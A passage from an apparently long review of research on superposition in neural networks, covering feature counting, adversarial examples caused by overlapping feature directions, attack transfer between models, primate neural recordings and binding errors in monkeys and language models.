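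In comments published with the paper, Adam Jermyn investigated how much data the network needs before it stores features. The threshold changed with sparsity but not with weight decay, and networks began to store features once each feature had appeared about 10 times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example and four features, instead of the five features it would normally have learned.

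If larger models behave similarly, they may not learn a feature for a warning sign that appears in only a few training images. A model could respond correctly to those images but miss the same sign on another road. Copying the images would make the sign more frequent, but the model might just memorize the copies, so adding varied images of the sign should help more.

### Counting effective features

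In networks trained on real tasks, researchers have to estimate the features before they can measure how tightly they are packed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A penalty on the total size of the coefficients in this sum keeps most of them at zero.

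For each dictionary direction i, they calculated its share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all the directions are equally active. Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the activity and three others have 1 percent each, F is 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the number of effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as superposition.

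In 100 toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the known feature directions. But the count depends on the sparse autoencoder's settings. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into smaller pieces. With a very strong penalty, the autoencoder suppressed real features. A moderate penalty made the count level off, but its absolute value still depended on the settings. They therefore recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoders have the same settings.

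The count also gives little weight to rare features, even those that matter for safety. If a layer has 100 equally active features, F is 100. Adding 100 more, each a thousandth as active, raises F only to about 101.

Bereska and colleagues used the count to study grokking, or delayed generalization. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network moved from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones. They suggest the network first used many packed features as a kind of lookup table, then replaced them with a compact method. The drop resembles the way the macaques' prefrontal code lost unneeded variables as the animals learned a rule.

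This result counts against the simple claim that more superposition means better generalization, but it does not show that superposition caused the memorization. The network may have needed fewer features because it had found the rule. The result also comes from one small network on one task.

Bereska and colleagues' experiment with dropout shows why a falling count of effective features is not a reliable sign of generalization. Dropout silences random units during training, which forces a network to spread information over several units. It reduced the number of effective features by up to half, but accuracy also fell. The researchers suggest that storing each feature redundantly left less room for others. Narrow networks lost more features than wide ones, which fits this explanation. In other experiments, adversarial training sometimes raised the count and sometimes lowered it.

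They also tried to compress networks that reversed or sorted short sequences. The number of effective features fell with the number of neurons until the networks stopped working, and never rose clearly above one per neuron. These tasks probably need most of their features on every input, so sparsity could not keep interference low.

### Capacity, loss and generalization

A layer's capacity, its loss on familiar data and its performance on unfamiliar data can change independently. Capacity is the number of features that a given decoder can recover. In the two-feature layer, the decoder can recover both features from one dimension when they rarely occur together, but not when they always do. Henighan and colleagues show with small training sets that a layer can also use its capacity to achieve a low training loss without learning features that work on new examples.

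Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. The results on width, correlated words and training speed concern the loss on data like the training data. They don't test what happens when features occur together in different combinations. Shi and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, found no general result that superposition improves generalization or behaviour on shifted data, or that it helps networks learn from fewer examples or use fewer parameters.

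A network can also store a feature without being able to compute with it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When training minimized a higher power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among all the features and spread the error much more evenly. How well a network of a given size handles rare features can therefore depend on what training minimizes.

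A prediction of how a packed layer will fail has to combine the overlaps between directions with the pattern of co-occurrence expected after release. When feature i is present, the average interference at its readout, before the ReLU, is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ E[fⱼ | feature i is present]

The first factor is a property of the model, and a developer who knows the feature directions can measure it before release. The second factor, the average value of feature j in inputs that contain feature i, can change in deployment. The same sum therefore describes both kinds of failure. In the two-feature example, the interference goes from −0.05 in training to −0.5 after release. For "Beatles", the interference is positive in ordinary passages and shrinks when the related words are missing.

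Researchers could test this prediction by training toy models with the same width and training loss but different overlaps, and then changing which features occur together without changing how common each feature is. The models whose interference changes most should lose the most accuracy, and the number of features per dimension should help little in predicting that loss. In a larger model, a developer could search for pairs of features with strong negative overlap and write test inputs that contain both, starting with pairs that would be dangerous to miss.

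## Adversarial examples and overlapping features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and random noise of the same size often doesn't change the answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as one cause, because an attacker can search for inputs that produce far more interference between features than ordinary inputs do.

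### How small changes add up

Suppose an image classifier has a readout for weapons, with a bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU. All feature directions have length 1, and the weapon direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An ordinary image without a weapon contains at most three of these other features, each with a value of 1. The interference is then at most 0.3, so the output is 0.

An attacker alters an image that contains none of these features so that each of the 100 rises by δⱼ = 0.1. Before the ReLU, the weapon readout is now

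Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ δⱼ + bᵢ = 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.7

The network detects a weapon that isn't there. Each change alone contributes only 0.01, which the bias would remove. If the 100 changes went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.1 in either direction, and the output would stay at 0.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out that such errors can also build up from layer to layer, because false features in one layer become inputs to the next.

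How much superposition helps an attacker depends on what limits the attack. If no feature can change by more than 0.1, changing the weapon feature itself moves its readout by only 0.1, while changing the other 100 moves it by 1. The advantage is much smaller if the limit applies to the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The 100 changes have a total length of 1, and a change of length 1 to the weapon feature alone would move the readout just as far. The best attack of length ε combines the two and moves the readout by

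ε √(Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²) = ε / √Dᵢ

The sum here includes the feature itself, and Dᵢ is feature i's share of a dimension. The weapon feature has a share of 1/2, so superposition makes the attack 1.4 times as effective. If five features shared each dimension equally, the factor would be 2.2.

### Varying superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from every feature being present in every input to each feature being present in 10 percent of inputs. They then shifted each test input by a tenth of the average input length, in the direction that increased the reconstruction error fastest.

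As the features became sparser, the networks stored more features per dimension and generally became more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis also repeated the original attack by Elhage and colleagues, which targets one readout at a time. With that attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at 0.99. Shi and colleagues report that in the original experiment, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

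However, vulnerability to the gradient attack dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis leave this dip for further study, but the geometry may explain it. Each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up small contributions from many features. The overlap is also negative, so raising one feature can hide the other but cannot cause a false detection.

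Changing the sparsity also changed the inputs being attacked, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, have made the networks with sparse data look more robust. They also tested the reverse, training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, which again suggests that the arrangement of the feature directions affects vulnerability.

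### Predicting the attack from the directions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated what the best attack should look like. In their synthetic task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into m dimensions, then computes a score for each of d classes. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, Stevinson and colleagues could require a successful attack to change the network's answer without changing the correct one.

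Let E be the matrix that maps inputs to the layer, and let w_a and w_b be the readout directions for two classes. Among changes of a given length, the one that most increases the score of class b relative to class a is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class entered the layer along nearly the same direction as that class's readout. The attack therefore changes the inputs for class c roughly in proportion to ⟨w_c, w_b − w_a⟩. This change is zero for every class except a and b if all the directions are perpendicular, but if they overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

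Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's inputs unchanged. If class 3 instead points along (1, −1)/√2, the attack reduces the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for either other class. With one input per class, an attack of length 1 shifts the gap between the class 1 and class 2 scores by 2 in the second arrangement, compared with 1.41 in the first. Both arrangements have 1.5 features per dimension, so they can't be told apart by that ratio.

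Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match is weaker evidence than it appears because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, so a gradient search should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap. An attack that doesn't use gradients matched less closely, with a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

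Changing the amount of superposition provides better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows accuracy under attack as Stevinson and colleagues added classes to layers of fixed width.

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
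|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline, because the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions reached 87.2 percent, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions reached 11.1 percent.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack designed for one model often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their linear networks have the same best attacks if the networks' feature directions differ only by a rotation or reflection. They then tested whether networks trained on similar data end up with similar arrangements of these directions.

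When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring and each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

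Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore offer limited protection. An attacker could train a substitute on similar data, design an image in which the substitute fails to detect a weapon, and upload it to a service that uses the secret model. The secret model could fail too, because the same co-occurrence pattern in the training data would have shaped both models' weaknesses.

It is less clear how often this would work against accurate classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues also adapted a large pretrained image model to a ten-class task, where it made almost no errors. Its class directions were evenly spaced, but their order varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that the less accurate models had learned similar arrangements because they found the same classes hard to tell apart.

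### Image classifiers with a narrow final layer

To test the account in larger networks, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers, which classify images. If overlaps shape the attacks, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car should also change the scores of other classes, by amounts predictable from those classes' directions. One such attack raised the score for ships and lowered it for horses.

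On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay made the network's code lower-dimensional. As the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

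These correlations describe the form of an attack but don't measure how often it succeeds. The next table compares accuracy on three versions of the test images: unaltered, altered by natural corruptions such as blur, and altered by an attack limited to changing each pixel by 2 levels out of 255.

| Width of the layer | Unaltered | Natural corruptions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
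| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rose with accuracy on unaltered ones, but accuracy under adversarial attack stayed low. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attacks does not result only from limited capacity. The experiments on class selectivity also gave different results for corruptions and attacks.

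The same table is evidence against superposition in the final layer as the main cause of vulnerability. A layer with a width of 10 has room for ten perpendicular class directions, yet only about 15 percent of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly afterward, compared with about 20 percent at a width of 2. The complete protection seen in the synthetic task therefore did not carry over. The cause could be interference in earlier layers or something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

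### What adversarial training does to features

If overlapping features are a major cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in real classifiers as it did in toy models. Researchers can only measure superposition indirectly in real classifiers, and two such measures have given different results.

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders to assess superposition. They studied versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that had been trained against attacks of different strengths on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When an autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, it reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder should find it harder to represent many overlapping features, and because they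 could not think of another explanation.

Robust networks may simply have fewer features active at once. Suppose a layer's features are all perpendicular, and an autoencoder with 8 available directions has to reconstruct its activations. It will do better if 8 features are usually active than if 20 are, although there is no superposition in either case.

Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong, multi-step attack increased the average number of active autoencoder directions in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks disturb many features at once. But a single-step attack increased it only to 128. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might also need more directions to describe any unusual activation.

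Bereska and colleagues instead measured the number of effective features, which depends on how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's directions. In small networks trained to tell two classes apart, adversarial training increased this number, up to twofold. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60 percent. In single-layer networks, adversarial training reduced the number on every task when the network had only 8 units, but increased it even with ten classes when the network had 512.

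In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training removed up to half the effective features in early layers and increased the number in late layers up to fourfold. The increase in late layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to drop features. Some results don't fit this pattern. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of effective features but stronger training reduced it.

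The two findings may be compatible. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet18 trained on it probably has less spare capacity, and Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a loss of features. An increase in effective features also doesn't necessarily mean more interference. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, it still has enough dimensions to keep them perpendicular. The number can also rise without any new features, if activity spreads more evenly over the existing ones.

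Neither measure shows how much the directions overlap or whether the overlaps add up at an important readout. The results show that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of effective features, but they don't show whether it reduces harmful interference.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop "non-robust" features, which are useful on clean inputs but easy for an attacker to change. Elimadi used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In one experiment, 30 features were robust and 70 were not. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, networks with ordinary training kept all 100.

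The experiment's setup made this result almost inevitable. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the others by 0.2, so the robust ones had 30 times the amplitude and counted about 900 times as much in the squared error. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 1 or more. A non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase it or create a false one several times its normal size. Representing such a feature would therefore help the network little. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove weak features that ordinary training keeps, but it doesn't show that the features real classifiers drop are the non-robust ones.

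Elimadi also restricted the tests to a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features. At lower sparsity, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at very high sparsity both kept them all.

If real networks do behave this way, training them to resist attacks could leave them less able to detect faint but important signals. A driving model trained to withstand tampering with road signs might become worse at recognizing a distant warning sign, because the sign produces only a weak response. A developer could check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on small, dim or partly hidden signs before and after adversarial training. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a network can reduce overlap without losing capacity.

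### Worst-case images for monkey neurons

None of the brain findings described so far predicted this mechanism. The closest is the smoothness bound from mouse visual cortex, which links sensitivity to tiny image changes with the spread of variance. But it does not cover overlapping features or predict which small changes would add up at a readout. The work on random mixing considers typical disturbances rather than the worst possible one.

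Neuroscientists have rarely tested worst-case inputs, because finding them requires detailed knowledge of how neurons respond. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque and trained a network to predict each site's responses. They used the network to design small image changes that should have a large effect on those responses, showed the changed images to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the network. They repeated these steps over six days.

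To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the change an attack caused in each response by that response's normal variation across images. Sites in the monkey's cortex were about 10 times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50 classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The gap between the monkey and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its neurons, whereas the attacks on the networks used their exact weights.

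The smallest changes had a total length of 1, which is less than the length of changing a single pixel from black to white. In a separate test, people detected these changes with 51 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. At an average length of about 4, changes to an image from a site's least preferred category made the site respond as strongly as it did to images from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred images.

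An earlier study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), also tried to alter primates' neural responses and choices. Guo and colleagues note that its image changes had lengths of 21 to 43 and were clearly visible.

These results are puzzling because monkeys and people seem to recognize objects reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate vision may be less robust than researchers assume, or that the brain corrects such errors at the population level. Another partial explanation could be that Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately. If a readout averages 100 sites and an attack affects only one, the readout changes by a hundredth as much as that site does. The experiment did not test an attack on the readout itself, which could push many sites in a harmful direction at once. It shows that neurons can be sensitive to tiny, targeted changes,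 but not that overlapping features cause the sensitivity.

Studies that compare networks with brains don't settle the matter either. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examines networks that predict activity in human visual areas. Many predicted it about equally well, but imperceptible image changes could drastically alter the standard networks' predictions. Networks with adversarial training were more stable, and image changes designed for them affected other models more consistently. McNeal and Ratan Murty think these changes may reflect directions that the visual system uses, but they tested only models of the brain.

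Other evidence suggests that robustness does not make a network more brain-like in general. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque area V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. These networks were slightly less similar to the brain than standard networks were, although earlier work had found that adversarial training improved the match to the primary visual cortex.

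Researchers could test this directly in animals by applying Stevinson and colleagues' method to a population of neurons. They would train a linear readout to distinguish several objects from the neurons' activity and measure how much the directions for the objects overlap. They would then design images to fool that readout and check whether the neural code for unrelated objects changed in the proportions predicted from the overlaps. To find out whether the brain corrects such errors, they would also have to check whether the images changed what the animal reported seeing.

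## Combining two concepts in monkeys and language models

Overlapping directions can also cause errors on ordinary inputs that combine two concepts. Researchers have used the angle between two codes to predict these errors in monkeys and language models. In their results, separate directions work better, which seems to conflict with the finding that a readout transfers best when directions are parallel.

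### Which value belongs to which offer

Suppose a monkey can choose between a likely reward on the left and an unlikely one on the right. Its brain has to represent two values and two positions, and track which value goes with which position. This is an example of the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene with several objects.

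Linear mixing cannot solve this problem. Suppose a population's response to an offer is the sum of a value code and a position code, and its response to two offers is the sum of its responses to each. A high value on the left and a low value on the right then produce high + left + low + right. Swapping the values produces the same total, so no readout can tell the two situations apart.

Encoding left and right values in perpendicular directions would prevent the mix-up. But a readout trained to recognize valuable offers on the left would be useless on the right, and the brain would need a new direction for every position.

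In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) looked for a compromise in recordings from six macaques. The monkeys saw two gambles one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, and chose one by looking at it. A coloured bar for each gamble showed how much juice the monkey could win and how likely it was to win. The researchers used each monkey's choices to estimate how much it valued each gamble.

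Johnston and colleagues then measured how strongly each neuron's activity depended on value when the offer was on the left, and again when it was on the right. The correlation between the two sets of measurements shows how closely the value directions align, as it did for the context directions in the macaques that learned a new rule. Noise lowers this correlation, so they also estimated a ceiling, the correlation that identical directions would show with the same noise.

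| Area | Neurons | Best described by nonlinear mixing | Correlation of left and right value directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 242 | 12% | between zero and the ceiling |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 156 | 12% | between zero and the ceiling |
| Pregenual anterior cingulate cortex | 255 | 10% | between zero and the ceiling |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 152 | 19% | below the ceiling, not clearly above zero |
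| Ventral striatum | 124 | 13% | between zero and the ceiling |

*Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found no sign that the two directions came from separate groups of neurons, one for left offers and another for right offers.

### Binding against generalization

A simplified version of their theory shows why partly separate directions are useful. Place the four combinations of value (high or low) and side at the corners of a rectangle, with a step of length s from low to high value. Then move each corner a distance t in its own direction, as in the distorted cube. The correlation between the left and right value directions is

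s² / (s² + 2t²)

When the population represents two offers at once, the correct arrangement and the swapped one are 2t apart. The rectangle adds nothing to this distance, so only the displacements protect against mix-ups. But transfer to the other side depends on the shared step s, just as it depended on the long edges of the cube.

The table gives the error rates when the whole step from low to high value, including displacements, is six times the standard deviation of the noise. Chance is 50 percent in both columns.

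| Correlation of value directions | Angle | Two values swapped | Value misread on the untrained side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 90° | 0.001% | 50% |

The error rate depends on the noise level as well as the angle. With a correlation of 0.9, the values are swapped 9 percent of the time at this noise level, but only 0.4 percent of the time if the noise is half as large. Johnston and colleagues also show that the range of codes with few errors of both kinds shrinks as the number of features, or of values per feature, grows. Avoiding both kinds of error is therefore harder for a language model that combines many concepts than for the monkeys.

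They could test the generalization half of the theory directly. A readout trained on offers on one side and tested on the other made almost exactly as many errors as the theory predicted. They could not observe mix-ups this way, so the mix-up rates are only predictions. The predicted rates were better than chance in every area except the ventral striatum, which seemed to favour generalization. The posterior cingulate cortex seemed to favour binding. The differences between areas are less certain than the overall pattern, because the exception in the 2022 version was the pregenual cingulate cortex.

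### The link with the monkeys' choices

If overlap causes mix-ups, monkeys should make more poor choices when the two value directions are closer together. The 2022 version reports this pattern in the orbitofrontal, pregenual cingulate and posterior cingulate cortex, using sessions with at least 30 neurons recorded at once. The correlation between overlap and the share of poor choices was 0.15 to 0.21 in the delay after an offer, so overlap accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation. The correlation was not significant while an offer was on the screen.

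In the 2023 version, Johnston and colleagues analyzed individual trials. They trained a readout to tell which side had the better offer, using trials with good choices. On trials with poor choices, its signal was weaker in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, but not significantly weaker in the pregenual cingulate cortex. A readout for whether the first or second offer was better showed no significant change in any of the three regions. If the monkeys had simply misjudged the values, both signals should have been weaker. However, the test used only 12 sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate cortex.

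The monkeys also chose poorly more often when both offers were good or both were bad than when one was good and one was bad, even when the difference in expected value was the same. This fits the geometry of the neural responses, which changed little when two similar offers traded places.

In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024) studied two monkeys that had to remember the colours of two squares, one above the other. A cue then showed which square's colour to report. The researchers estimated that one monkey reported the wrong square's colour on 8 to 19 percent of trials and the other on 4 to 8 percent.

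If the colours had been swapped in memory, neural activity before the cue should have resembled the swapped arrangement. Only one monkey showed any sign of this. After the cue, both monkeys' activity on error trials looked as if they had remembered the arrangement correctly but selected the wrong colour. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* describes a continuing debate about whether such errors are true binding failures. The equivalent in a language model would be an activation that represents both facts correctly, followed by a later layer that retrieves the wrong one. Measuring the angle between the two facts' representations would not reveal this error.

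### Scoring a combination before running it

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also make binding errors. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) attributes these errors to codes that use the same features for different objects. It argues that a separate code for every combination would prevent the errors but harm generalization, which is the same trade-off as in the monkeys.

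*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found such reuse in the model Qwen2.5-VL. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar codes. When the model searched for a green T, for example, its attention went mainly to other objects that shared one of its features, such as a green L or a red T.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used overlap to forecast which combinations a language model would get wrong. Their compositional interference score needs only the directions of the separate concepts. Let S be the set of directions that represent the concepts in a combination C, |S| the number of those directions, and aᵢ the ith direction. The score is

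CI(C) = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The score is the largest total overlap that any one direction has with the others, divided by the number of directions. For two directions, it is half the absolute value of their cosine, so it is 0 at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees. If three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the direction with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.2 has the largest total, and the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

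For example, to score the question of when the author of *1984* was born, Lu and colleagues took the model's activations for "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell", without running the combined question. They first subtracted the average activation of similar prompts, because differences between prompt types otherwise dominated the angles.

The forecasts did require some combined inputs, because Lu and colleagues used a validation set of 10 percent of the examples to choose which layer to measure. A developer also has to know that Orwell is the author to write the second prompt.

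### Invented commands

Lu and colleagues began with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a model translates into a sequence of actions. They trained small transformers on 4 to 80 percent of the distinct commands but kept the total number of training examples at 100,000. The models' width, the number of dimensions in each layer, ranged from 8 to 64.

To test the score, they ranked the commands from most to least interference and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of errors among the commands at the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets the model's overall error rate. The table shows some of the results.

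| Width | Share of commands in training | Overall error rate | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 32% | 0.051 | 0.089 |

The score did better than the error rate in all 11 settings where Lu and colleagues report this test, although sometimes only slightly. At 64 and 80 percent, every model wider than 8 got more than 99 percent of commands right, which left too few errors for a reliable test.

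The result generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so the difficulty of longer commands does not fully explain it. It was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where some errors seemed to come from confusing similar words, for example, jumping three times in response to "jump twice".

### Multi-step questions and facts in other languages

The next test used two-step questions like the one about Orwell. Lu and colleagues kept only those for which the model could answer both steps separately. All three models still got most of the combined questions wrong.

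| Model | Overall error rate | Ranking by interference | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | 41% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | 24% |

These forecasts depended on subtracting the average activations. Without that step, the ranking for Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.778, slightly worse than random, and questions with more interference were more likely to get a correct answer. For OLMo and Qwen, the questions with the highest interference scores were also not the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of this overlap may be helpful interference, which the score cannot distinguish from harmful interference because it ignores the sign of the cosine.

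The score was less reliable for whole categories of questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, categories with more interference had significantly lower accuracy (correlation of −0.61), but the correlations in OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) were not significant.

Lu and colleagues measured how much a fact's direction in English overlapped with a group of directions that represented another language. They then forecast which facts the model would fail to recall in that language. The table shows how far the ranking exceeded the error rate across ten languages.

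| Model | Languages above the error rate | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 of 10 | +0.059 (Korean) | +0.200 (Dutch) |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 of 10 | +0.014 (Japanese, not significant) | +0.170 (Ukrainian) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9 of 10 | −0.011 (Chinese) | +0.175 (Russian) |

Lu and colleagues think the score may have failed for Chinese because Qwen's training data included a lot of Chinese text. The model may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-based fact with the language, in which case the angle between the two would not matter.

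These differences are large enough to help a developer decide what to test first. In Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B failed on 22 percent of the facts, and ranking the facts by interference scored 0.42, so a tester who started with the facts that had the most interference would find errors about twice as often as one who chose facts at random. But many combinations with low interference also fail, so a low score is not evidence that a combination is safe.

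### Two kinds of angle

The monkeys' partly shared value directions are compatible with a score that is better for wide angles, because the best angle between two directions depends on what they represent. Separate directions work best for different variables that a network has to represent at the same time, while a shared direction works best for the same variable in different contexts, as in an abstract geometry.

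| Pair of directions | Best angle | Problem with the wrong angle |
|---|---|---|
| A threat in English and a threat in French | near 0° | a detector trained on English misses threats in French |
| A threat and the French language | near 90° | French text shifts the threat detector's readout |
| How threatening each of two people is, in one conversation | in between | at 0° the model cannot tell who made the threat, and at 90° a detector trained on one person fails on the other |

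The values of the left and right offers, like the threats from two people, are one variable in two positions, but the monkey also has to hold both values at once. Other results from Johnston and colleagues follow the same rule. The code for an offer's value was similar whether the offer came first or second, because only one offer was on the screen at a time. But when the monkey saw the second offer while remembering the first, the two values had perpendicular directions in every brain area.

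Li, Chrysanthidis and Brincat (2026) found that the geometry can change within a single trial. While monkeys held two options in memory, the lateral prefrontal cortex kept the first and second separate. Once the monkeys could decide, the code for the chosen option rotated into directions that represented the required action in the same way, whichever option had come first. *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* reports that a decision code stayed the same across problems but was nearly perpendicular to the codes for the stimuli.

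The clearest support from artificial networks comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They considered a linear readout that learns several two-valued concepts from a limited set of their combinations. They proved that the readout can classify every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever suitable set it learned from, only if the code is a sum of vectors, one for each concept's value, and the changes for different concepts are perpendicular. In such a sum, changing a concept's value always shifts the code by the same vector, whatever the values of the other concepts.

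The requirement for identical probabilities is strict, and real models only partly meet these conditions. In several families of pretrained image models, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 (an angle of roughly 57 degrees), while steps for different concepts averaged about 0.1 (roughly 84 degrees). Models whose codes were closer to a sum of separate contributions also did better on unseen combinations. This correlation mainly supports the shared direction for each concept, and it is weaker evidence that perpendicular directions improve accuracy.

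Uselis and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can classify every combination of concepts correctly only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as concepts. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a linear readout must fail on some combinations, though these are rare when concepts are sparse.

### Does the angle cause the errors?
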